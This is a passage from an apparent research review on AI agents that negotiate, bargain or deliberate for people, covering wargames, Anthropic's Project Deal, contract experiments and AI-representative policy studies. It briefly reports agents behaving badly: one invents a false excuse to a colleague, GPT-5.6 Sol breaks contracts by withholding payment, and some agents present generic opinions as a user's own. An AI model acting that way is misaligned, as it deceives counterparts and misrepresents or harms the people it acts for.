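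Other simulations push their agents towards a deal. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, re-examined the six-party game of Abdelnabi and colleagues, whose standard prompts tell agents to cooperate and give priority to reaching a deal. They found two features of the scoring program that could inflate the success rate. It lowered the proposer's minimum score by 10 points in every game, although the prompts offered those points only as a bonus for unanimity. And if the proposer's last message contained no readable deal, the program used an earlier deal. An agreement rate from such a game partly reflects the instructions and the scoring, so it can't be compared with Andric's figures as a measure of how readily models agree.

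### Wargames with human players

Studies of military wargames have compared AI models with people, which Andric's study did not do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts play a wargame in 48 teams, and ran the same game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft-carrier group near Taiwan. Each team advised the president on how to respond and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to advise again. There were 21 possible actions over the two moves.

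GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that were not statistically significantly different from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire at the Chinese boats. Its higher count doesn't make it the safest substitute for the experts, because the count gives an action that could start a war the same weight as any other.

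A single model wrote the discussion for each simulated team. The speakers gave short statements and rarely disagreed, even when prompts stressed the need for discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths didn't significantly change their choices, so a planner couldn't have used these simulations to find out whether a more stubborn mayor would change the power-cut deal.

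Those models are now several generations old. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of students at American universities. The students played countries and organisations in crises involving the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from short menus. The models received the same briefings and menus.

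The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models were hardly better than chance at predicting a particular group's choice.

Solopova and colleagues interpret the fall as models and people diverging over time. But part of the fall may occur because the second-round figures exclude the wildfire exercise, which had only one round and produced the closest match of the four. The study also doesn't show how closely human groups would match each other, because no second set of student groups played the same roles, so a 33% match could be close to the best possible.

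Both studies record which actions players chose, not how the crisis was settled. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closer to showing how crises end, because recent models play the leaders of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises that last many turns. Under pressure from an opponent, the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Real leaders sometimes do both. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and a simulation in which nobody backs down would not have produced that ending.

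### Tests against real conflicts

To find out whether a simulation predicts what the real parties did, researchers need disputes whose outcomes they know.

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds five large games from position papers about climate policy. The papers came from a training exercise in which participants played countries, although the title refers to real negotiation data and Andric mentions the benchmark as a possible source of real records. GPT-5.2 extracted what each party most wanted to secure or avoid, and conventional programs, not language-model agents, then played the games. The benchmark scores them by how much the parties gain compared with acting alone. It doesn't compare the results with what the participants in the exercise agreed, so it can't show whether simulated negotiations end differently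 from real ones.

Benac and colleagues interviewed people who negotiate in humanitarian crises and concluded that real agreements often grow from a series of small, binding deals. Their games include such deals, which Andric's scenarios leave out, and a party can't take back a commitment. Some goals are linear, so that meeting three of four requirements earns 75% of the value, while others earn nothing until all four are met. Preventing the blackouts is an all-or-nothing goal. If the town commits its 10 megawatts on Monday and the factory then refuses to move, the town has closed its swimming pool without preventing the blackouts.

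The value of an early commitment depends on what the other parties do later, and the programs' results varied heavily with their assumptions about that later behavior. In the climate games, a program that expected others to carry out credible threats gained 26.6 points over no negotiation, while one that considered only the immediate payoff gained 18.9. One that assumed the good outcomes would happen anyway lost 82.7, although that figure is very uncertain because there were only five games. In randomly generated games where parties had both much to gain and much to lose, the program that considered only the immediate payoff did best. Simulated negotiators that misjudge how people follow up on early deals could therefore reach a very different outcome from real ones, even if they understood everyone's goals.

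Role-play by people is the older standard for predicting how real negotiations end. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gave students disguised descriptions of eight real disputes. Some acted out the parties' meetings, and the decision they reached served as a forecast. Other students, and experts in game theory, read the descriptions and picked the most likely decision from a list. Green excluded anyone who recognised the real case. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

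| Dispute | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Student role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
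| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight disputes. The most common role-play ending matched the real outcome in seven of them, which supports running a simulation several times. The result surprised people interested in the subject. Before seeing it, 77 academics, students, managers and others guessed how accurate each method would be, and their median guesses were 40% for role-play and 50% for game theorists.

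The role-players were students with no pay, water or company of their own at stake, and they surely didn't talk like Syrian ministers or football players' representatives. They still reached the real decision about twice as often as people who only thought about the dispute. This is good evidence for simulation's defenders, because it suggests that role-players can behave very differently from real negotiators and still produce useful forecasts.

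People predict decisions in conflicts better by acting out the roles than by imagining each party's position. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked individuals to imagine themselves as each party in nine conflicts and predict the decisions. Students were right 33% of the time and postgraduates at a naval school 31%, against 28% by chance. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. The interaction seems to provide information that one person can't easily work out alone. Language models may not benefit in the same way, since a single prompt produced better forecasts of AI policy than a set of role-played agents in the work described earlier.

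Eight disputes are too few to measure the method's accuracy precisely. The lower Wilson bound for seven correct out of eight is 0.53, so the method could be right only slightly more than half the time on other conflicts. For six of the eight, Green drew up the list of possible decisions after the dispute was over. In three disputes, most of the independent raters thought that no option on the list fully matched what had happened. Choosing among three or four broad endings is also easier than predicting the terms of a settlement. A role-play could correctly forecast that the factory and the town would settle without showing whether the factory would give up 11 megawatts or 13.

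Researchers could give language-model agents the same test, but not with these eight disputes, because the models' training data may cover them. Green recommends using unresolved conflicts, which would solve that problem. A team could write briefs for several current disputes, list the possible endings, publish the agents' forecasts and wait for the disputes to end. It could also have human groups act out the same briefs, to see whether the agents add anything to the older method, and ask a single model for its forecast, to see whether the agents need to negotiate.

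## Whether people approve the deals AI agents strike for them

Role-play can forecast how a dispute will end without anyone asking the parties whether they like the outcome. An AI agent that represents a real person must also reach deals that person approves of, because the person has to live with them. Most experiments can't test for approval because their agents trade imaginary goods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment in which agents traded real people's belongings, and the owners then had to hand them over.

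### A market with no human sign-off

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person received $100 for their agent to spend, and the company settled the balance afterwards with a gift card.

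The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. A program gave them turns at random, and on each turn an agent could list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. Once trading began, nobody could step in, and the agents didn't ask their users to confirm a deal or consult them during a bidding war. Anthropic says it would not recommend this arrangement outside the experiment.

The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market counted, and it was one of the all-Opus pair. Participants didn't learn which one it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

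In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was close to the midpoint of 4. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The interviews were short, so the agents knew little about their users. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one the user already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had guessed the person's taste so well, but concedes that a human probably wouldn't have made the purchase. During talks about lending a colleague a dog for the day, another agent made up an excuse for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving house.

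The ratings are encouraging but weak evidence of approval. A fairness average near 4 could mean that most deals were balanced, or that half favoured the buyer and half the seller. Only 52 of the 69 people finished the survey. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents, and they were selling colleagues things they wanted to get rid of.

Participants couldn't refuse a deal because they had agreed in advance to exchange whatever their agents traded. The swaps show that people kept this promise, but not how many of the 186 deals they would have approved if given the choice. No group of employees traded the same goods without agents, so the experiment also can't measure the gap between the agents' outcomes and those people would have reached themselves.

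### Worse prices, same ratings

Anthropic could still compare its two models, because many of the same items sold in more than one market. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

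Very little of this showed in the ratings. Fairness averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The survey also asked people to rank everything their agent had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that chance alone would often produce (p = 0.345). With so few people, a preference for Opus would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had chosen it. If 70% of all users preferred the stronger model, a survey of this size would miss that preference about half the time.

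The 11 people weren't necessarily mistaken. They ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer the market in which their agent found the book they wanted, even at a slightly worse price. The survey showed people the results of all four markets, so some could have compared prices, but outside an experiment the bike's owner would see only the $38 price.

People also couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less. Carefully approving an agent's instructions may therefore have little effect on the result, although Anthropic cites another study in which people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

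### The help people want and the help that pays

Project Deal offered only full delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) let people try three kinds of help in Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game. An Advisor recommends a move, which the player can change or ignore. A Coach comments on a move the player has drafted. A Delegate makes the move, and the player can't veto it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided on every turn whether to use the help.

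The 243 participants played in groups of three. Each group played three games, one with each kind of help, and the players then said which kind they would choose if they played again. The table compares their answers with each group's total gain, as a share of the theoretical maximum. Groups of people without AI had reached 53.7% of the maximum in the earlier experiment.

| Help available | Players who would choose it | Change in group gain |
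|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | – |

The Delegate's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. It is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so participants weren't randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

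Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". When players asked the Advisor for an offer, they changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. Only about 30% of players changed an offer after the Coach commented on it. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept to their original answer 96% of the time. Haste may partly explain this. The model took more than 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, leaving players with an Advisor or a Coach little time to think about its suggestions.

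People had little reason to trust the Delegate, because the instructions deliberately didn't mention that the model outperformed human players. One participant preferred the Advisor because "I still have full control". In a game with an average bonus of $4.50, control may easily be worth more than a few extra cents. Control may matter even more to a factory manager who has to explain a bad deal to the owner.

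As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which the agent's deal goes through unless the user stops it within a set time. They warn that users who feel they must check every deal will lose the benefit of delegating. Silence also counts as consent under a veto window, so if the power-cut talks ended shortly before midnight and the window closed at 1 a.m., the factory's owner could be committed to 12 megawatts before waking up.

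### Disadvantages that a signature can hide

A user who signs whatever the agent accepts relies on the agent to recognise a bad deal. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do. Two agents negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, covering deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup and a series of payments over eleven weeks. In most versions, ingredients could rise in price, spoil or fail to arrive. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles in every combination, each instructed to maximise its own payoff.

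The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. The researchers then calculated what each side could expect to gain if both kept to the contract and otherwise made the best possible decisions. In 24 of the 159 contracts (15.1%), at least one side could expect to do worse than with no deal at all. This is the agreement trap, and the agents fell into it mainly when supplies were most uncertain. Even then, a simple program that lowered its demands step by step could find contracts that benefited both sides. The agents also left out clauses covering short deliveries unless their prompts encouraged them to add some.

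These agents represented nobody, so the study doesn't show whether people would have approved the contracts. But it shows that an agent's acceptance is poor evidence that a deal beats the fallback, even when the agent is told to maximise a payoff it can calculate. Requiring a person's approval might not catch the error, because a restaurant owner who reads such a contract has to estimate the same price swings and spoilage that the agent misjudged, probably in less time.

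People may also approve the terms but object to what the agent does next. In a separate test, Sajja and colleagues gave the models finished contracts to carry out. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games against a supplier that kept to it, usually by withholding the final payment after everything had arrived. Telling agents not to break contracts, or telling them that the two sides would deal with each other again, made breaches much rarer.

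Sending an agent can leave its user worse off even if it bargains exactly as the user would. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (November 2026), Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri had groups of three divide 12 points, which lost value the longer the players took. Any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. Each player's screen labelled the other two as "Human" or "AI", but all 2,234 players were people, and none knew how they were labelled on the others' screens.

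In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled Human. Players labelled AI were left out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from their smaller shares in the agreements they did join. Opening offers already showed a difference. When a player labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4.

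The gap was £0.160 when the instructions described the AI players as independent and £0.148 when they described them as acting for a person. That is little difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The owner of the glass factory might therefore get worse terms by sending an agent, simply because the mayor is less generous towards software.

The gap also appeared, at about £0.12 per round, in agreements that all three players accepted. The players labelled AI accepted these deals without knowing about the label, so their consent couldn't show that the label had cost them money. Project Deal could not have detected this penalty because agents represented everyone, and *Choose Your Agent* could not because it hid which players were using AI.

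Godazgar and colleagues tested a narrow kind of bargaining, in which players communicated only by choosing divisions on a grid. Their analysis leaves out nearly a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group, mostly because they dropped out. The penalty could be smaller if an agent can explain its offers, or if the parties already know the person it represents.

### Saying yes when nothing depends on it

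The 46% of Anthropic's participants who said they would pay for an agent did not have to pay anything, and the question, as reported, did not include a price. Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay "hypothetical bias." They have studied it for decades, largely because governments use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as clean groundwater.

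In *Referenda Under Oath*, Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2017) compared group votes on real and imagined donations. At a laboratory in Paris, people earned money by answering quiz questions, then voted in groups of five on a donation to a wildlife charity. If a majority voted yes, all five would give €11 to "adopt" a dolphin. Each group voted five times, and one randomly chosen vote decided the outcome. The donation was real for half of the groups, while the instructions asked the other half to imagine that it was.

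In imaginary votes, 61.0% of ballots were yes, compared with 22.3% in real votes. Majority voting widened the difference, with groups passing the proposal in 41 of 60 imaginary votes but only 5 of 60 real ones.

Uncertainty about the dolphin doesn't explain the bias, which was larger among people who voted the same way all five times (68% of imaginary votes and 18% of real ones were yes) than among those who wavered (48% and 40%). In other groups, the researchers asked people to sign an oath to tell the truth before the experiment began. Imaginary yes votes were less common in these groups, at 49.3%, but the difference could be due to chance, and they were still far more common than real yes votes.

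A real vote can also be misleading if supporters vote no because they expect someone else to pay. *Incentive Compatible Referenda and the Valuation of Environmental Goods* (Taylor, 1998) removed that possibility. American students voted on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to print guides about contaminated wells for households in Albuquerque. The organisation behind the guide had closed the programme and agreed to print only as many copies as the group paid for. Under majority rule, students then had no reason to misstate whether they wanted the guides at that price. The proposal still won a majority when the vote was hypothetical and lost when it was real.

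Surveys can predict binding votes well when respondents believe their answers count. For *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, Vossler and Watson surveyed voters in Middleborough, Massachusetts, before a 2010 referendum on raising property taxes to pay for open space, recreation and the protection of the water supply. The table shows their result alongside those of the two experiments.

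| Proposal | Yes in a survey or imaginary vote | Yes in a binding vote |
|---|---|---|
| €11 each for a wildlife charity (Paris) | 61.0% | 22.3% |
| $10 each for guides to contaminated wells (Georgia) | 58.4% | 40.5% |
| Higher property tax (Middleborough) | 50.7% | 53.5% |

The Middleborough average combines two groups that answered very differently. Among people who thought the survey might influence policy, 57.4% said yes, compared with 25.6% of those who thought it would have no influence. Some of the second group may have disliked both the tax and the town government. But their answers show that people who expect no consequences don't always say yes too often, although they did in the laboratory. Johnston and Joglekar (2005), in *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda*, also found no hypothetical bias when they compared survey answers with a later binding vote.

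A planner can't correct a yes to a hypothetical deal with a standard discount, because estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay vary widely. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated it by 21% on average, and by more for more valuable products. Another review, *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, pooled 159 comparisons from 50 papers and found that people said they would pay about 3.2 times what they actually paid.

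### What a binding yes can show

A satisfaction rating can show that people dislike a deal or resent how it was reached, but they don't have to choose between the deal and an alternative. In a hypothetical vote they do choose, but the choice has no consequences for them. When they decide whether to ratify a deal, they have to live with the result. If the factory's owner signs for 12 megawatts, the utility gets a commitment and learns that the owner prefers the deal to the blackouts, at least as far as the owner understands both.

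A refusal is harder to interpret. In Taylor's experiment, if a majority voted no, there would be no guides. In many real talks, a refusal only leads to more negotiation, so the owner might reject 12 megawatts in the hope of getting 11. Researchers who use ratification to measure preferences therefore have to make the offer final.

Even binding approval doesn't show how well an agent bargained. The owner would sign for either 14 megawatts or 11, so an agent that gave away too much would get the same approval as one that held out. People approve a deal if it is better than their fallback, even if their agent could have got them a better one. Anthropic found its weaker bargainer only because it had a second price for the same bike to compare.

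A repeat of Project Deal could measure both. Before any real goods or money changed hands, the company could show each person the deals their agent had made and the offers it had turned down, and let them cancel any of the deals or accept any of the offers. A second group of employees could trade the same items without agents, so that someone whose agent had sold a bike could see whether a person would have got more for it.

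## Whether people accept group policies drafted by their AI representatives

Each sale in Project Deal had one buyer and one seller, and either agent could leave without a deal. When a group writes a policy, nearly everyone has to give something up. Even if an agent represents its user accurately, the group can still adopt a policy the user dislikes. The main studies of such groups ask people how satisfied they are, but none ends with a binding vote on the policy.

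### Predicting what a citizen would choose

In 2018, well before researchers could build good political agents, César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen trains a software agent to express their views on individual proposals. Citizens would no longer have to choose between parties that each offer a whole programme.

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether language models could predict people's choices between policy proposals. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models predicted the other half's choices from their age, sex, education, location and political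 leaning.

The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted volunteers' choices correctly 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually beat a simple rule that left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. But they were more accurate for liberals and graduates than for other people, and some of their answers depended on which proposal came first. In this test, two volunteers with the same description would get the same prediction, so the models represented types of voter better than individuals. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for a real system.

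They also report that support for AI in government can be much weaker in elections than in surveys. In one survey, over 60% of people said they would approve of giving an AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, a candidate who campaigned as an "AI Mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Those voters were judging a single AI politician, though, and might feel differently about their own AI agent.

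Later systems start from interviews. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had an AI interviewer talk to 90 Americans about the minimum wage and the hiring of foreign workers. GPT-4.1 then predicted from the transcripts whether each person supported two policies on these subjects, and was right 82% of the time. The interviewer had asked for opinions on both subjects, so the model often only had to recognise a stated opinion. Agora is a teaching tool in which students rewrite a policy and watch the predicted support change. The 82% figure covers only the two original policies, and support for a rewritten one could be harder to predict.

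*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) extends the method to political parties. It builds agents from the records of Swiss lawmakers and has agents from the same party deliberate. Researchers can check a personal agent against that person's own answers, but a party has no single set of answers. The town in the power-cut talks has the same problem, because its agent would speak for tenants, shopkeepers and swimmers who disagree.

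### Policies that satisfied every simulated group

In their study of pluralistic agents, Anthis and colleagues had AI agents write policies together. The researchers began with 368 simulated personas, and the agents discussed how to govern swarms of AI agents that work with little human direction. Each discussion had five agents, and each agent first interviewed the persona it represented. In every round, each agent posted one message, then a neutral agent called the Policy Writer drafted three to ten rules. The Policy Writer could end the discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth.

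All 1,000 discussions ended after the fifth round because the agents had already agreed. Before each discussion, every persona named the one rule it most wanted. Personas found that rule in their group's final policy 90% of the time, and the average rating for how well the policy represented a persona's view was 4.65 out of 5.

The personas also judged a policy from a group in which they had no agent. That policy contained their favourite rule in 69% of cases, and they gave it an average rating of 3.97. Much of their satisfaction therefore had little to do with being represented. The groups tended to write similar policies, and 916 of the 1,000 required a human to approve some kinds of action. The personas were also language models, which tend to give favourable ratings.

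A written policy can avoid conflict by including everyone's favourite rule or by staying vague. The factory and the town could both endorse "a fair reduction in evening demand", but would start to disagree once someone specified the number of megawatts. Anthis and colleagues therefore gave later groups a fixed budget to divide among four priorities, so a group could give more to one only by giving less to another. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and people's ownership of their data.

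### How an agent gains influence over a budget

The team measured each persona's influence by comparing the budget it wanted with the one its group adopted. The similarity score is 100 minus the total variation distance between the two budgets, so a group that allocates 10% of the money differently than the persona wanted scores 90.

The team ran 6,000 discussions and lost 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. In the remaining 5,947, they randomly varied the agents' instructions, the speaking order and the model behind each agent. Agents had more influence when they spoke later in each round, or when their personas told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred percentages. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the four other models, and Mistral Large had less.

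A second experiment of the same size used only Gemini models and produced the same pattern. The table shows how much each change raised the similarity between the persona's budget and the group's.

| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | 0.34 |
| Stating the persona's preferred percentages | 2.45 |
| Exaggerating those percentages | 2.12 |
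| Speaking one place later in each round | 0.44 |

The gains from longer messages are small, but so was the benefit of having an agent at all. The final budget was 75.0% similar to a persona's own when its agent took part and 68.8% when it did not, a difference of 6.2 points. At 0.36 points for every ten words, lengthening messages from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, more than half of that benefit.

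A mayor who knew this could tell the town's agent to talk at length and concede little. If everyone gave that instruction, most of the advantage would disappear, since a budget can't move towards all of them at once. Stubbornness also carried no risk in these experiments because the Policy Writer always produced a final budget, whereas in the power-cut talks it could lead to blackouts if every agent refused to concede.

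### Taking part, being represented or leaving it to one AI

The team then recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. After excluding 68 people who failed an attention check, they had 746. Each person went through three processes in random order, with a different AI policy topic each time:

- In direct discussion, the person joined a chat with four AI agents playing other people, and the Policy Writer drafted a budget.
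- With an AI representative, the person answered three questions and the agent then spoke for them in a similar chat.
- In the single-AI process, the Policy Writer interviewed the person, read four interviews with simulated people and wrote the budget alone.

The representatives could say little because they had only three rounds and instructions to keep most messages to between 5 and 15 words.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, the AI representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. This order is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' chip game, in which more people chose an Advisor than a Delegate.

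Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The share varies a good deal with the measure. The table gives each process's advantage over the single AI in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Measure | Representative's advantage | Direct discussion's advantage | Share of gap recovered |
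|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Final comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The satisfaction questionnaire asked about one process at a time, while the 58% comes from the final comparison, in which people who had tried all three processes compared them. That probably makes the 58% more useful to someone deciding which process to offer. The fairness figure is less precise than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between direct discussion and representation runs from −0.01 to 0.12. If the 0.30 in the table is exact, representatives may have recovered anywhere from about 60% of the gap to all of it.

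Any such share also depends on how low the alternative scores. On the 10-point scale, representatives scored 0.8 above the single AI and direct discussion scored 1.5 above it, so representatives closed 53% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on rounded averages. If the single AI had scored a point lower, at 5.1, representatives would have closed 72% of the gap with the same rating.

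Participants generally thought their agents represented them accurately and said only things they would have said themselves. Yet these judgements explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion. More accurate agents might therefore do little to reduce that preference, at least among people who miss having a say. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Others were glad to let an agent speak for them because they had trouble keeping up with the chat.

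The team also varied how cooperative each representative was. People with less cooperative agents were more favourable to being represented, compared with speaking for themselves. Another participant felt that "my agent was steamrolled". Users therefore seem to like the assertiveness that gave simulated personas more influence, so a service competing for users would have good reason to offer assertive agents. Eighty per cent of participants were at least moderately worried that people could use manipulation to influence the process.

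### Liking the process without ratifying the policy

Most items on the satisfaction questionnaire were about the process, including whether it was "wonderful" and whether the person would recommend it to a friend. One statement, "I am satisfied with the outcome", was about the result. Anthis and colleagues combine the answers into a single score, so someone who enjoyed the interview but disliked the budget could still give a high rating.

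Nobody had to accept the budget, either. No money depended on it, and the study didn't specify what would happen if a participant refused. The representatives were instructed not to accept it on anyone's behalf. The study therefore recorded neither of the decisions needed to measure the approval gap.

The study also can't show whether five people would have chosen the same budget as five representatives, because even in direct discussion, the participant was the only human among AI agents. When the researchers asked participants to compare being represented with a discussion among humans, they were evenly split, but they had to imagine the human discussion.

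A follow-up could measure both gaps. Groups of five people and groups of their five AI representatives could each divide a real sum of money among four charities. Every participant would then choose between the group's division and an equal split, knowing that one randomly chosen answer would decide where the money went. People would therefore have a reason to read the group's division, and rejecting it would have a definite consequence.

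### Silence from absent users

Participants in that study followed each process and rated it as it went along, but most HABERMOLT users are away when their agents deliberate for them. Low and colleagues report 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions on the platform, or about 15 opinions per agent.

Each agent keeps a written memory of what it has learned about its user. At regular intervals it checks the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information. It writes an opinion, ranks the statements that agents have proposed, and may propose one of its own. The site then picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares each pair of statements by how many agents rank one above the other.

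When a new statement arrives, which can happen at any time, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking and recalculates the winner. The statement stays there until the agent moves it. An agent can therefore help a statement win even if the agent has never ranked it and its user has never read it. Low and colleagues call this "lazy consensus". It keeps the process moving, but "consensus" normally suggests that people have agreed.

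The opinions also become more alike when agents write them from memory, without a new interview with the user on the topic. Low and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is higher when texts are closer in meaning. Opinions in the same deliberation averaged 0.745 when written from memory and 0.649 when written just after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive.

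Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from memory, and users chose whether to give an interview. Those who did may already have had more unusual views. Similar opinions could also be accurate if users agree. Still, a model that fills gaps in its information about a user with its usual answer would produce this pattern. For example, an agent with no information about furnaces might write a sensible but generic paragraph about fairness for the glass factory.

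The researchers had two AI models, rather than the users, judge whether the winning statements represented the users. For each agent, the models decided whether it would prefer a statement from one of ten methods or a simple alternative written by one AI. The site's own method won 62% of the clear decisions according to GPT-5.4 mini and 93% according to Claude Haiku 4.5. For statements from a single AI told to be specific, the win rates were 26% and 87%. The judges disagreed about whether most agents would prefer those statements, so neither judge's decisions can replace asking the users.

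The judges did agree that the site's winning statements were vague, rating them 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted law). They rated the specific statements 3.9 and 2.9. As with the policies on AI swarms, general wording makes agreement easier but gives decision-makers less to act on.

The site's low revision rate, 8 users out of 91, is the share of users whom an agent misrepresented, multiplied by the share of those users who noticed and acted. If every misrepresented user acted, about 9% had been misrepresented. If one in ten acted, the figure would be 88%. (The 8 also include any users who revised an accurate opinion because they had changed their minds.)

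A planner can therefore infer little about consent from silence unless people are paying attention. Suppose 30% of users would object to what their agent wrote, but only one in ten of those users notices and acts. Then 28% of the users who stay silent would object. If nine in ten noticed and acted, that figure would fall to 4%.

Some HABERMOLT users probably stayed silent because they weren't paying attention. Low and colleagues recorded 15 times when users told their agents what was wrong with an opinion, and roughly half came after a one-off email that pointed users to risky entries. Users toned down claims that were too strong, added positions the agent had left out and asked for simpler language. One changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", a difference that could decide in a negotiation whether the swimming pool closes.

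A correction updates the agent's memory for future deliberations but doesn't change similar opinions it has already submitted. Users also have more to check as their agents do more. To avoid relying on silence, the planners could ask a random sample of silent households for a yes or no on the actual plan.

### Trust in an agent one helped to build

Even a person's statement that an agent represents them well can be poor evidence that it would make a particular decision as they would. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents that would express their preferences about household energy. Each person completed a survey, and Microsoft Copilot running GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, tested the agent on three scenarios and refined it when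 its answers seemed wrong.

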